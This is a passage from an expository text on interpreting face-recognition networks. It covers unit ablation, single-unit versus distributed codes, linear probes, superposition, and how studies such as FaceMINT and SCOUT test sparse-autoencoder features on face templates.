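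The same difficulty arises in animal brains. Temporarily silencing a certain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers its song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect overstates the region's own contribution. In language models, the immediate effect can instead understate a component's contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for the silenced one within the same run.

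### From having an effect to having a role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A unit is causally relevant if changing it changes the network's behaviour. Its causal role is the computation it performs, and silencing units with different roles can produce the same drop in accuracy.

If silencing a channel makes a network worse at recognizing people, that channel might signal that a face is present, encode the distance between the eyes, or suppress responses to the background. To tell such explanations apart, Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what each one predicts, including what should stay the same. Suppose a network labels every picture with either a person's name or an object category. If the channel signals that a face is present, silencing it should make the network misclassify people as objects. If it encodes the distance between the eyes,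 the network should mistake people for others with different eye spacing, and rarely for objects. Overall accuracy on faces could fall by the same amount in both cases, so one has to check which wrong labels the network gives.

Prince and colleagues also silenced the face units in only the first five layers and measured activations in the sixth. These fell much more for pictures of faces than for other pictures. The early face units therefore help drive later responses to faces, which is a more specific finding than a loss of accuracy at the output.

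Researchers can also raise a unit's activation on a picture without a face. If the unit signals a face to the rest of the network, the later layers should then respond more as they do to a real face. That result would show that the unit can drive those responses, which silencing alone can't show. It wouldn't show how often the unit is active when there is no face, because the test overrides the activation that the picture would have produced.

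## Single units against the whole template in recognition networks

The 512 numbers in a face template are the activations of 512 units, so researchers can delete some and test how well the rest can be used to identify people. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, did this with a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They tested 50 random subsets of each size, from 256 units down to 2. They also measured how much each unit's activation revealed by itself.

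### Deleting most of the template

The test used 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people. For identification, Parde and colleagues compared about 31 million pairs of photographs, using the cosine similarity of the units they had kept. The area under the ROC curve for telling same-person from different-person pairs was close to 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4 and 0.72 with 2. The choice of units made little difference, and a second network with a different design showed the same pattern.

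An area under the ROC curve of 0.95 is still far too low for a passport gate. If the similarity scores of same-person and different-person pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a system with this area would accept only about 22% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand, and fewer than 1% at one in a million.

Small subsets of units could work well either because all the units carry the same strong cue or because each carries a different one. About 95% of the correlations between units were between −0.17 and 0.17, which favours the second explanation. Parde and colleagues compare this to recognising a dog from either its tail or its snout.

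They tested two other properties with the same templates. For sex, they trained a classifier on photographs of 3,231 people and tested it on photographs of the other 300, then repeated this with a different test group each time until they had tested every photograph. For viewpoint, they used linear regression to predict how many degrees the head was turned from the front. The last two columns of the table describe single units. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in a unit's activation that the property accounts for.

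| Property | All 512 units | Fewer units | Units with a significant relation | Average variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | ROC area about 1.0 | 0.80 with 4 units | 100% | 69.1% |
| Sex | 91.1% correct | Steady decline | 71.5% | 0.45% |
| Viewpoint | Within 7.35° | At chance with 32 units | 54.7% | 0.20% |

The figure for identity is somewhat inflated. With only about six photographs per person, identity would seem to explain 16% of the variation even in random activations. But it explained 66% in the weakest unit, so every unit did separate people.

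For sex, even the best unit explained only 4.1% of the variance. If activations follow bell curves, a threshold on that unit would classify about 58% of faces correctly in a set with equal numbers of men and women, and a threshold on an average unit about 53%. Someone who recorded these units one at a time would probably conclude that the network does not encode sex, although the whole template predicts it correctly nine times out of ten.

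### How weak signals add up

Suppose a unit's average activation is 11 for faces with glasses and 10 for faces without, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. A threshold of 10.5 classifies faces correctly only 54% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the difference between the averages. If we average n such units whose noise is unrelated, the difference between the groups is still 1, but the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 5/√n.

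| Units averaged | Standard deviation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 54% |
| 25 | 1 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 98% |

Information spread over many units like this is called a distributed code. No single unit in the example is a glasses detector, and deleting any one would make almost no difference.

The same arithmetic gives roughly the measured accuracy for sex. Based on the variance explained, a typical unit's average responses to men and women differ by about 0.136 standard deviations. With 512 such units and noise that is uncorrelated between them, a weighted sum would separate the groups by 0.136 × √512, or about 3.1 standard deviations, and classify 94% of faces correctly. Parde and colleagues measured 91.1%. Most of the noise in this calculation is information about the person's identity. The classifier needs labels because units that respond more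 to men must have weights of the opposite sign from units that respond more to women.

Averaging helps much less when the units share noise. If every pair of units in the glasses example had a noise correlation of 0.1, averaging even a million of them would give the correct answer only 62% of the time.

Subtracting one unit's activation from another's can also reveal a signal that is weak in each. Suppose that two units both give 4 for Anna and 9 for Ben when the person faces the camera. When the person turns away, the first unit's activation rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1. The first unit then gives 5 for Anna and 10 for Ben, so its activation still depends mostly on who the person is. But the first unit minus the second is 0 when either person faces the camera and 2 when either turns away, so the difference depends only on head pose.

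Viewpoint may be encoded partly in combinations of units that cancel out identity. Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis, which ranks weighted sums of units by how much they vary across templates. Information about identity was mainly in the first 150 sums, sex mostly in sums 150 to 200, and viewpoint in those beyond 200, which vary little. Each unit contributed about equally to all three kinds of sum. Because the network's units are only weakly correlated, canceling out identity probably takes many of them, which would help explain why viewpoint prediction failed with 32 units.

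### Single units that identify a person

In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) found units that looked far more specialised. They trained their network, DeepID2+, on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. Its top layer also had 512 units. On average, a photograph activated 292 of them, and a unit was active for 57% of photographs. Sun and colleagues call this moderately sparse.

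Much of the information was in which units were active. Replacing every activation with 1 or 0 reduced accuracy on pairs from LFW only from 98.70% to 97.67%. Treating units as on or off gives some idea of why a few of them can separate many people. Four such units have 16 possible patterns and twelve have 4,096, enough to give each of the 3,531 people in the later experiment a different pattern if the units never made mistakes.

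Sun and colleagues picked a different unit for each person, choosing from the 512 units' responses to the face and to its mirror image. For some people, none of whom were in the training data, the best unit could distinguish that person from everyone else with about 97% accuracy, giving equal weight to photographs of the person and photographs of others. If the unit is 97% accurate on each group and the person appears in one photograph in 1,000, only about 3% of the photographs that activate the unit would show that person.

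Some units identified a person by staying inactive. For example, a unit might be active for George Bush and inactive for Colin Powell, so its inactivity is evidence for Powell. The images that most activate such a unit would never show this.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, tested the units in every layer of VGG-Face with 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They called a unit identity-selective if its average activation differed significantly between people (P < 0.01). They classed a selective unit as single-identity if its average response to one person was more than two standard deviations above its overall mean, and as multiple-identity if its average responses to several people were that high.

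A classifier using the identity-selective units could tell the celebrities apart, which is unsurprising given how Wang and colleagues chose the units. But it could also tell 50 other people apart after training on their photographs. A classifier using the unselective units failed at both tasks, even when the two groups of units were the same size.

To test whether the network needs identity-selective units, Wang and colleagues silenced them in the convolutional layers. Silencing all the single-identity units did about as much harm as silencing a random 10% of units. Silencing the multiple-identity units had almost no effect, but silencing both groups did as much harm as silencing a random 30%, so each group could partly make up for the loss of the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that identity-selective units are critical. That conclusion depends on how many units they silenced, because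 if single-identity units made up 10% of the network, they would be no more important than units picked at random. Silencing an equal number of unselective units would be a better comparison.

Silencing 70% or more of the units in every convolutional layer left the network unable to identify faces. This is compatible with the good results from 3% of a template, because deleting part of a template leaves the remaining numbers unchanged, whereas silencing units in every layer disturbs the inputs to all later layers, and the damage accumulates. Silencing 30% of the units in a single layer had little effect on later layers, except when that layer was the first.

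### Single units that predict attributes

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, looked for units that reveal attributes such as sex or glasses. They trained six copies of a 50-layer recognition network and tried to predict 40 attributes from each convolutional layer. For each attribute, they scored every unit's relevance, kept the eight best in each layer, and used validation photographs to choose one. They then measured its accuracy on separate test photographs, so unlike the search for the YouTube face unit, they did not select and test a unit on the same data.

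The table gives percentages of correct answers. The last column is for the same networks after further training on the attributes themselves.

| Attribute | Best unit | Best layer | Trained on attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 96.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Wavy hair | 70.5 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Blurred photograph | 69.8 | 83.4 | 95.2 |
| Narrow eyes | 75.2 | 71.3 | 85.6 |
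| Average of all 40 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 90.2 |

On average, one unit came within 6 points of a whole layer, although the gap for blur was almost 14 points. For narrow eyes, one unit did better than the whole layer. This must be due to the limits of the classifiers, because a layer contains all the information in its units. High accuracy is less impressive for rare attributes. If 6% of the photographs showed glasses, always answering "no glasses" would score 94%. Sex is a better test because both answers are common.

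Diniz and Schwartz also found that an attribute doesn't always go with high activation. For each of the top eyeglasses units, they averaged the 100 faces that activated it most and the 100 that activated it least. Glasses sometimes appeared in the average of the faces that activated the unit least. This matches the inactive units in DeepID2+.

### Chosen units and random units

The results for sex seem to conflict most. Diniz and Schwartz found a single unit that predicted sex correctly 96.2% of the time, while the best unit in Parde and colleagues' network would be right about 58% of the time. But Diniz and Schwartz searched every convolutional layer, and Parde and colleagues measured only the top layer. In the middle layers, Diniz and Schwartz could predict attributes about as well from the eight best units as from the whole layer. In the last layers, the eight best units did much worse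 than the whole layer for most attributes. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that units there become specialised for identity and that information about attributes spreads out among them. The two studies also used different networks and photographs, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap.

For identity, both groups studied top layers but set different tasks. Sun and colleagues looked for the best unit for one named person. A unit that is very active for Bush can pass this test even if it gives the same activation for Powell and a thousand other people. Parde and colleagues chose units at random and used the same ones for every pair of people. Their network could easily contain units that pass the first test, and they expect that someone recording from its units would find most of them "identity-tuned". They prefer the term "identity-separator units", because low and medium activations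 also help to tell people apart.

These experiments do not test whether a unit signals that a face is present. Parde and colleagues used only images in which their network detected a face, although the collection they drew from also contains 10,040 images without faces. Wang and colleagues note that their results concern differences between people, not between faces and objects.

### What a linear probe can show

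The classifier that predicted sex from templates is an example of a linear probe, a method that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced under this name. It learns, from labelled images, a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts the property:

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the probe's weights and bias, and g turns the sum into a prediction ŷ. Comparing one unit with a threshold is the special case where all but one of the weights are zero.

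If a probe succeeds on new images, the activations must contain information about the property, but the network itself may never compute the probe's weighted sum. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes that early work largely assumed that a network uses the information a probe finds.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three numbers as input and has three hidden units. The first unit adds the first two numbers, the second adds all three, and the third copies the last number. The output has a weight of 1 on the second unit and 0 on the others. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units give 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit predicts the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but setting that unit to zero or a million leaves the output at 9.

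A failed linear probe is also hard to interpret. Suppose a unit gives −1 for a head turned left, 0 for a frontal view and 1 for a head turned right. No single threshold on the activation separates turned heads from frontal ones, but its absolute value does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable. A more flexible probe might find information that a linear probe misses, but it might also learn the task itself rather than reveal what the network has already computed. So the failure of linear regression to predict viewpoint from 32 units doesn't prove that those units contain no information about viewpoint.

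Templates contain a lot of information that recognition doesn't obviously need. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tests whether 113 attributes can be predicted from FaceNet and ArcFace templates. Attributes that can change from one photograph to the next were especially easy to predict, even though training is meant to make templates insensitive to them.

Researchers can test whether recognition benefits from such information by removing it and measuring accuracy again. *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition* (2020) reports that reducing the information about sex in templates slightly lowered accuracy in deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *TEMPER* (2026), which compares methods for removing sex and ethnicity, reports that removal brought the false match rates of different groups closer together but raised the false non-match rate. These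 results suggest that recognition benefits from the information, but removing it may also remove other details that help to tell people apart, such as the shape of the jaw. It is also hard to be sure that the information is gone. According to *TEMPER*, a classifier trained after removal can still predict the attribute even when the classifier used during removal can only guess.

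## Sparse autoencoders applied to face recognition templates

Unlike a linear probe, which can find an attribute only if someone has labelled photographs for it, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It represents each template as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each entry, or feature, stands for. Rot and Grm (2024) tried this on face templates in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and larger studies from the University of Ljubljana have followed.

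### More features than units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The activations for one input are then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are the directions and each a is the strength of one feature. The number of features, m, is larger than the number of units, and most of the a's are zero for any one input.

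For example, two units could represent three features if "beard" has the direction (1, 0), "glasses" (−0.5, 0.87) and "hat" (−0.5, −0.87). A face with only glasses gives (−0.5, 0.87), which no other single feature produces. But glasses and a hat together give (−1, 0), the opposite of a beard, and all three together give (0, 0), the same as a face with none of them. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes superposition as exploiting this sparsity.

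Both units in the example are polysemantic. The first unit's activation rises with a beard and falls with glasses or a hat, and the second's rises with glasses and falls with a hat. When there are more features than units, some units must respond to several features. This goes further than a distributed code, because many attributes also share the same units.

A template can hold only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold many thousands of nearly perpendicular ones, because random directions in 512 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and units may be less mixed in some networks than in others. For instance, training had aligned many concepts with single channels in the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied.

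### Rewriting one template

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes an activation for every feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the template from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, z is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the dictionary vector of one feature. Training adjusts these weights to minimise

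L = |x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours descriptions with few active features. The training objective of the 2012 YouTube network had the same two kinds of term. Here, though, the recognition network is already trained, and its weights don't change.

The penalty also makes activations smaller than the true feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If a template consists of one feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder's estimate of the strength would be only 0.9. As with the YouTube network, the autoencoder can also lower its penalty by using small activations with large decoder weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually prevent this by keeping every dictionary vector at length 1.

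The TopK variant drops the penalty. It keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write its encoder as

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

where b_pre is a learned list of numbers that the encoder subtracts from every input.

If K is 1, the encoder uses the same three directions as the dictionary, and all biases are zero, then the template (−0.4, 0.8) in the two-unit example scores −0.40 for "beard", 0.90 for "glasses" and −0.50 for "hat". TopK keeps only the 0.90. The decoder multiplies it by the "glasses" direction and gets (−0.45, 0.78), so the squared error is about 0.003. The autoencoder's own output would be only "feature 2, strength 0.90", and a person would have to find out that feature 2 means glasses.

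### FaceMINT and its 65,536 features

In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues trained four types of sparse autoencoder on templates from two recognition networks, a convolutional AdaFace model and a transformer called SwinFace. A transformer learns how to combine information from different parts of an image. Each autoencoder represented the 512 numbers of a template in terms of 65,536 features and took about two hours to train on a single graphics card.

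The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but they used many features. The TopK autoencoders kept 200 features per template for SwinFace and 400 for AdaFace. JumpReLU autoencoders, which discard activations below a learned threshold, used an average of 941 for AdaFace, more than the 512 numbers they had to reproduce. Even with 65,536 random directions, one could reproduce any given template exactly as a weighted sum of 512 or fewer, so good reconstruction with 941 features is little evidence that those features mean anything.

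Rot and colleagues sampled 200 features per autoencoder to interpret, choosing from those active on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 photographs. They excluded rarer features, which had too few photographs to interpret unless they belonged to a single person. They also checked some features that were active on more than a tenth of the photographs, and the overwhelming majority of these had no visible pattern. For each sampled feature, two examiners separately looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most, and a meaning was accepted only if they agreed on it. The researchers report that relatively few features had an obvious meaning, and they show 16 examples.

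They then asked 89 people to describe in their own words what the top photographs for a feature had in common. The table shows the share of people whose answer agreed with the researchers' label for each of eight features.

| Feature | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Caricatures and comics | 98.9% |
| Infants | 97.7% |
| Bald white men | 97.7% |
| Bindi (a dot on the forehead) | 88.8% |
| Overweight | 59.6% |
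| Squinting | 24.7% |
| Red cheeks | 19.1% |
| Large forehead | 16.9% |

The two examiners had already agreed on every feature in the survey, so the low figures suggest that agreement between two people who know what they are looking for is a weak test. For example, the examiners had agreed on "large forehead", but only 15 of the 89 respondents mentioned anything similar. The respondents came from the researchers' own groups and social media circles, and the researchers decided which answers counted as agreement.

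Like the top images of the Monarch unit in AlexNet, these photographs don't show which faces activate the features weakly. Many also show the same people. The 256 top photographs for the bindi feature showed only 41 people, and 92 showed the same person. For "older men, beards" there were 65 people, one of whom appeared in 77 photographs. Rot and colleagues found an average of 144 people per feature, compared with 196 in the sets that activated the features least, and consider the difference minor. But the photographs alone can't rule out that the bindi and "older men, beards" features partly respond to particular people.

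### Removing the beard from a photograph

Editing a photograph can help separate the attribute from the person. Rot and colleagues removed the supposed attribute from photographs and recomputed the feature's activation. They edited 62 photographs for the bindi feature and 16 for each of the other features.

| Feature | Edit | Activation before | Activation after | Cosine between the two templates |
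| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older men, beards | Remove beard | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Baseball caps | Remove cap | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Bindi | Remove bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Bald white men | Add hair | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Eyeglasses | Remove glasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

A beard is necessary to activate the beard feature, at least in these photographs, but the edits don't show that it is sufficient. The feature's label is "older men, beards", and testing whether age also matters would require adding a beard to a young man's face. The bindi feature kept almost a quarter of its activation after the edit, so it probably also responds to something else in these faces, unless traces of the bindi remained.

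Rot and colleagues also conclude that the edits switched off only the feature in question, because the number of active features fell by only one or two in most cases. But this count doesn't show which features changed. It would also fall by one if 100 features switched off and 99 others switched on, and in a TopK autoencoder it can hardly change at all.

The cosines suggest that much more changed. The templates in the beard test had an average length of about 21.8. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, removing a feature with an activation of 1.67 from a template of that length leaves a cosine of at least 0.997 with the original. The measured cosine was 0.73. Either removing a beard changes many features, or the editing altered other parts of the face. The edited faces still counted as the same person, since the recognition thresholds were 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace.

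These experiments tested what drives a feature. They didn't test whether the network's decision uses it, because the autoencoder is an addition that the recognition system never consults. A passport gate compares templates, so the test would have to change the template itself. One could subtract a single feature,

x′ = x − zₙdₙ

where dₙ is the dictionary vector of feature n, and measure how the false match and false non-match rates change. Subtracting a random feature of similar strength would serve as a control.

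*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a network that recognises types of aircraft. The procedure encodes the activations of a late layer, sets one of 8,192 features to zero, decodes the result and lets the network finish its classification. As controls, Sharma removed random features and also encoded and decoded the activations without removing any, since an imperfect reconstruction can itself change the classification. The results suggest that some features matter for the classification, but that the relevant information is often spread over several. Some features were also narrower than a short label would suggest, such as one that responded mainly to rear landing gear, but only on the Boeing 737.

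### Searching for a feature by description

FaceMINT starts with a feature and looks for its meaning, whereas in *SCOUT*, by Todorov, Rot and colleagues, the user describes a concept in words and a program looks for a matching feature. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on templates from four recognition networks. The autoencoders used BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features for a whole batch of templates, so some templates can use more than the average of 32 and others fewer.

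The program uses CLIP, the network trained on images and text, to score photographs against descriptions. For "bald", the positive descriptions were "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", and the negative ones were "thick hair", "voluminous hair" and "hair parting". The program takes the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest. The selectivity of feature n for concept c is then

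Sₙ(c) = rₙ⁺(c) − rₙ⁻(c)

where r⁺ is the share of high-scoring photographs on which the feature is active and r⁻ is the share of low-scoring ones. A feature that is active on 90% of the bald group and 2% of the other has a selectivity of 0.88. This is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which Gale and colleagues used to choose a threshold for the Monarch unit.

The program keeps the ten most selective features and applies a second rule to each. It collects the 10,000 photographs that activate the feature most, with repeated people removed, and drops the feature if CLIP assigns fewer than 80% of them to the concept.

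The two rules partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The first checks how often the feature is active on clear examples, and the second checks that its strongest activations fit the label. Neither measures precision on ordinary faces. The negative examples for "bald" are the people with the thickest hair, so selectivity doesn't measure how often the feature is active on receding hair or a shaved head. Both rules also depend on CLIP, so if it confuses baldness with old age, both could accept a feature for old men.

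### Moving a template towards "bald"

To test a feature, Todorov and colleagues add its dictionary vector to a template and rescale the result to length 1:

x′(α) = (x + α d̃ₙ) / |x + α d̃ₙ|

Here d̃ₙ is the dictionary vector scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the change. A decoder, a separate network that draws faces from templates, then turns the new template into a picture, and CLIP scores how bald the person looks. The descriptions used for this scoring played no part in choosing the feature. With α = 0.4, the average baldness score over 100 templates from LFW rose by between 0.28 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the recognition network.

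The pictures changed as predicted, but the effect measured depends on the template, the decoder and CLIP together. A decoder trained on photographs of real people might draw an older or more masculine face along with the bald head, and the baldness score wouldn't measure that change. To partly address this problem, Todorov and colleagues repeated the test for four other concepts with two different decoders. They used CLIP for all the scoring, and the scores rose with both decoders, though by different amounts.

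They also report that the new template stays similar to the old one, while image-editing programs change templates much more for a similar gain. At their method's maximum gain for "bald", 0.92, the cosine similarity between the old and new templates was 0.91. StyleCLIP, which edits the picture, reached a gain of 0.96 with a cosine similarity of 0.49.

Much of this similarity follows from the formula. If the dictionary vector is perpendicular to the template, the cosine between the old and new templates is

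cos = 1 / √(1 + α²)

which is 0.98 for α = 0.2, 0.93 for α = 0.4 and 0.71 for α = 1. Almost any direction in 512 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a given template, so adding a random direction would leave about the same similarity. A high cosine therefore isn't evidence that a feature is independent of identity. An image editor has no such guarantee, because the recognition network has to compute a new template from the edited picture.

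### The identity test

Todorov and colleagues tested more directly whether the system still recognises the person. They added each of the 8,192 dictionary vectors in turn, at a strength of α = 1, to one of the two templates in pairs from LFW. They had set the match threshold beforehand to give a false match rate of one in a hundred. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that the system then rejected.

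| Network | Unchanged | Average direction | Worst direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| CosFace, transformer | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| ArcFace, convolutional | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The worst direction for any network added 0.50 percentage points. That is 15 pairs if the test used LFW's standard 3,000 same-person pairs, which would fit the percentages.

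This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to edit templates, but the test is easy to pass. The threshold accepts 10,000 times as many strangers as one set at the one-in-a-million rate in NIST's border tests, and most same-person pairs in LFW score far above it. Suppose two templates of one person have a cosine of 0.70. Adding a perpendicular direction of strength 1 to one of them lowers the cosine to 0.49, still well above the 0.25 threshold that Rot and colleagues give for AdaFace. A random direction would have the same effect, and Todorov and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

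The test also leaves out false matches. Adding the same direction to two strangers' templates would make them more alike, as a face-present signal would, but the experiment changed only one template in each pair, so it couldn't show this effect.

The result also does not show that recognition makes no use of baldness, because the experiment added features to templates. Testing whether recognition uses a feature would require removing it from templates that already contain it.

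The features also describe only part of each template. The cosine between a template and its reconstruction was between 0.77 and 0.83. Squaring these values shows that the reconstruction can account for 59% to 69% of the template's squared length. The dictionary doesn't capture the rest, which is at least three tenths. Todorov and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a small dictionary that is quick to search. FaceMINT's reconstructions, by contrast, are nearly perfect but need hundreds of features each.

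### Kinds of face, but not the presence of one

All the labels in both studies describe kinds of face, such as infants, bald men or people in baseball caps, and none means "this is a face". The closest is the feature for caricatures and comics, which separates drawn faces from photographed ones.

The training data alone would explain this, because both teams trained their autoencoders on templates from Glint360K, a collection of face photographs. If the templates did contain a signal that was equally strong for every face, the decoder could represent it in the constant b_dec, which it adds to every reconstruction. Using a feature instead would take up one of the few features that can be active for each template, without improving the reconstruction. Sharma subtracted the average activation from the aircraft data before training for a related reason, so that the features would describe differences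 between examples and not what they all share.

To reveal a face signal, a sparse autoencoder would need activations from pictures with and without faces. These could include templates computed from pictures of landscapes and chairs, but the recognition network never learned to handle such pictures. The hidden layers of a face detector would be a better source.

### Would random features do as well?

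A large dictionary will contain some features that look meaningful by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual quality measures can distinguish these from features learned in training.

They first built artificial data from 3,200 known directions. Each example was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of the directions. They trained four types of autoencoder and counted a direction as found if some dictionary vector had a high cosine similarity with it. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, the type used in *SCOUT*, found 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8, although its reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real data, TopK found 43%, while the other three types found between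 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

This is a reason not to judge a dictionary by its reconstructions. Todorov and colleagues checked the "bald" feature by other means, so this doesn't mean that the feature is false. Also, 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions are much more crowded than 8,192 in 512.

In the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma 2 and kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK. "Concept" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where guessing gives 0.50. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

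| Version | Variance explained | Concept | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary stays near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, then predict from the description which other texts would activate it. The predictions were about 90% accurate for the fully trained version and 88% for the one whose dictionary stayed near its random start. They conclude that these measures can't be used to establish that a dictionary is meaningful.

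The conclusion holds, but the vectors in the best-performing "random" dictionary could still move during training, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Such a vector can be 0.8 times the random direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, far more than a random vector in 2,304 dimensions would. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this to about 0.31, and the scores for concepts and editing then fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. The version with a completely fixed dictionary was clearly worse at editing. So training did contribute something, but a feature can score well without pointing very closely at what it supposedly represents.

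Most of this evidence comes from language models. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP's image network by looking at the photographs that activated each feature. Some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in two of the four layers were ambiguous, so the difference wasn't always sharp.

Face templates may be especially prone to this problem, because training places similar faces close together. The photographs furthest along a random direction in template space may well resemble each other, much as Szegedy and colleagues found for random sums of units. Neither *FaceMINT* nor *SCOUT* reports a comparison with random dictionaries. Repeating the 89-person survey with random directions mixed in would be an inexpensive way to make this comparison.

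### False discoveries

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, treats identifying real features as a multiple-testing problem. Testing 8,192 features for a link to baldness at the 1% level should yield about 82 that pass by chance.

Enkhbayar's method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier then receives all the real features and all the knockoffs. Each real feature gets the score

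W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

An irrelevant feature is equally likely to do worse or better than its knockoff, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive scores are due to chance. The method chooses the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is at most 10% of the number of features kept.

The test used the 512 most active features from a small language model and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method kept 129 features with scores of at least 0.158. Its rule requires the number of features scoring −0.158 or lower, plus one, to be no more than 10% of the number kept, so there can be at most 11 such features.

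Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, because a feature for past tense or for the names of actors could be real and have no link to whether a review is positive. The guarantee also depends on approximating the features with bell curves, which is doubtful for activations that are often exactly zero.

For *SCOUT*, attributes that occur together in real faces are a bigger problem than chance. A typical feature is active on about 0.4% of templates, so with 1,024 photographs in each group, chance would rarely produce a selectivity above 0.02. But bald people are more often men and more often old, so a statistical test would correctly find a link between "bald" and a feature for old men.

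### What the defenders say

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself. Peng and colleagues had already defended the method against earlier negative results. In one, classifiers using sparse autoencoder features did no better at 113 tasks than classifiers using the language model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues reply that such tasks start from a known concept, so simpler methods are available, and that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

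This defence fits the face studies well. Few people would have thought of labelling photographs for bindis or comic drawings, but FaceMINT's features included both without anyone specifying them in advance. Such discoveries still need testing. Once a bindi feature has been suggested, a probe trained on labelled photographs can check it.

Another criticism is that an autoencoder trained on the same activations from a different random start can learn substantially different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) partly answers this by reporting that the features which fail to reappear still cover, as a group, much the same set of directions each time. Training may therefore find roughly the same region in each run but divide it into different features. For face templates, it would help to train the same autoencoder several times and check whether a "bald" feature with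 nearly the same direction appears in every run.
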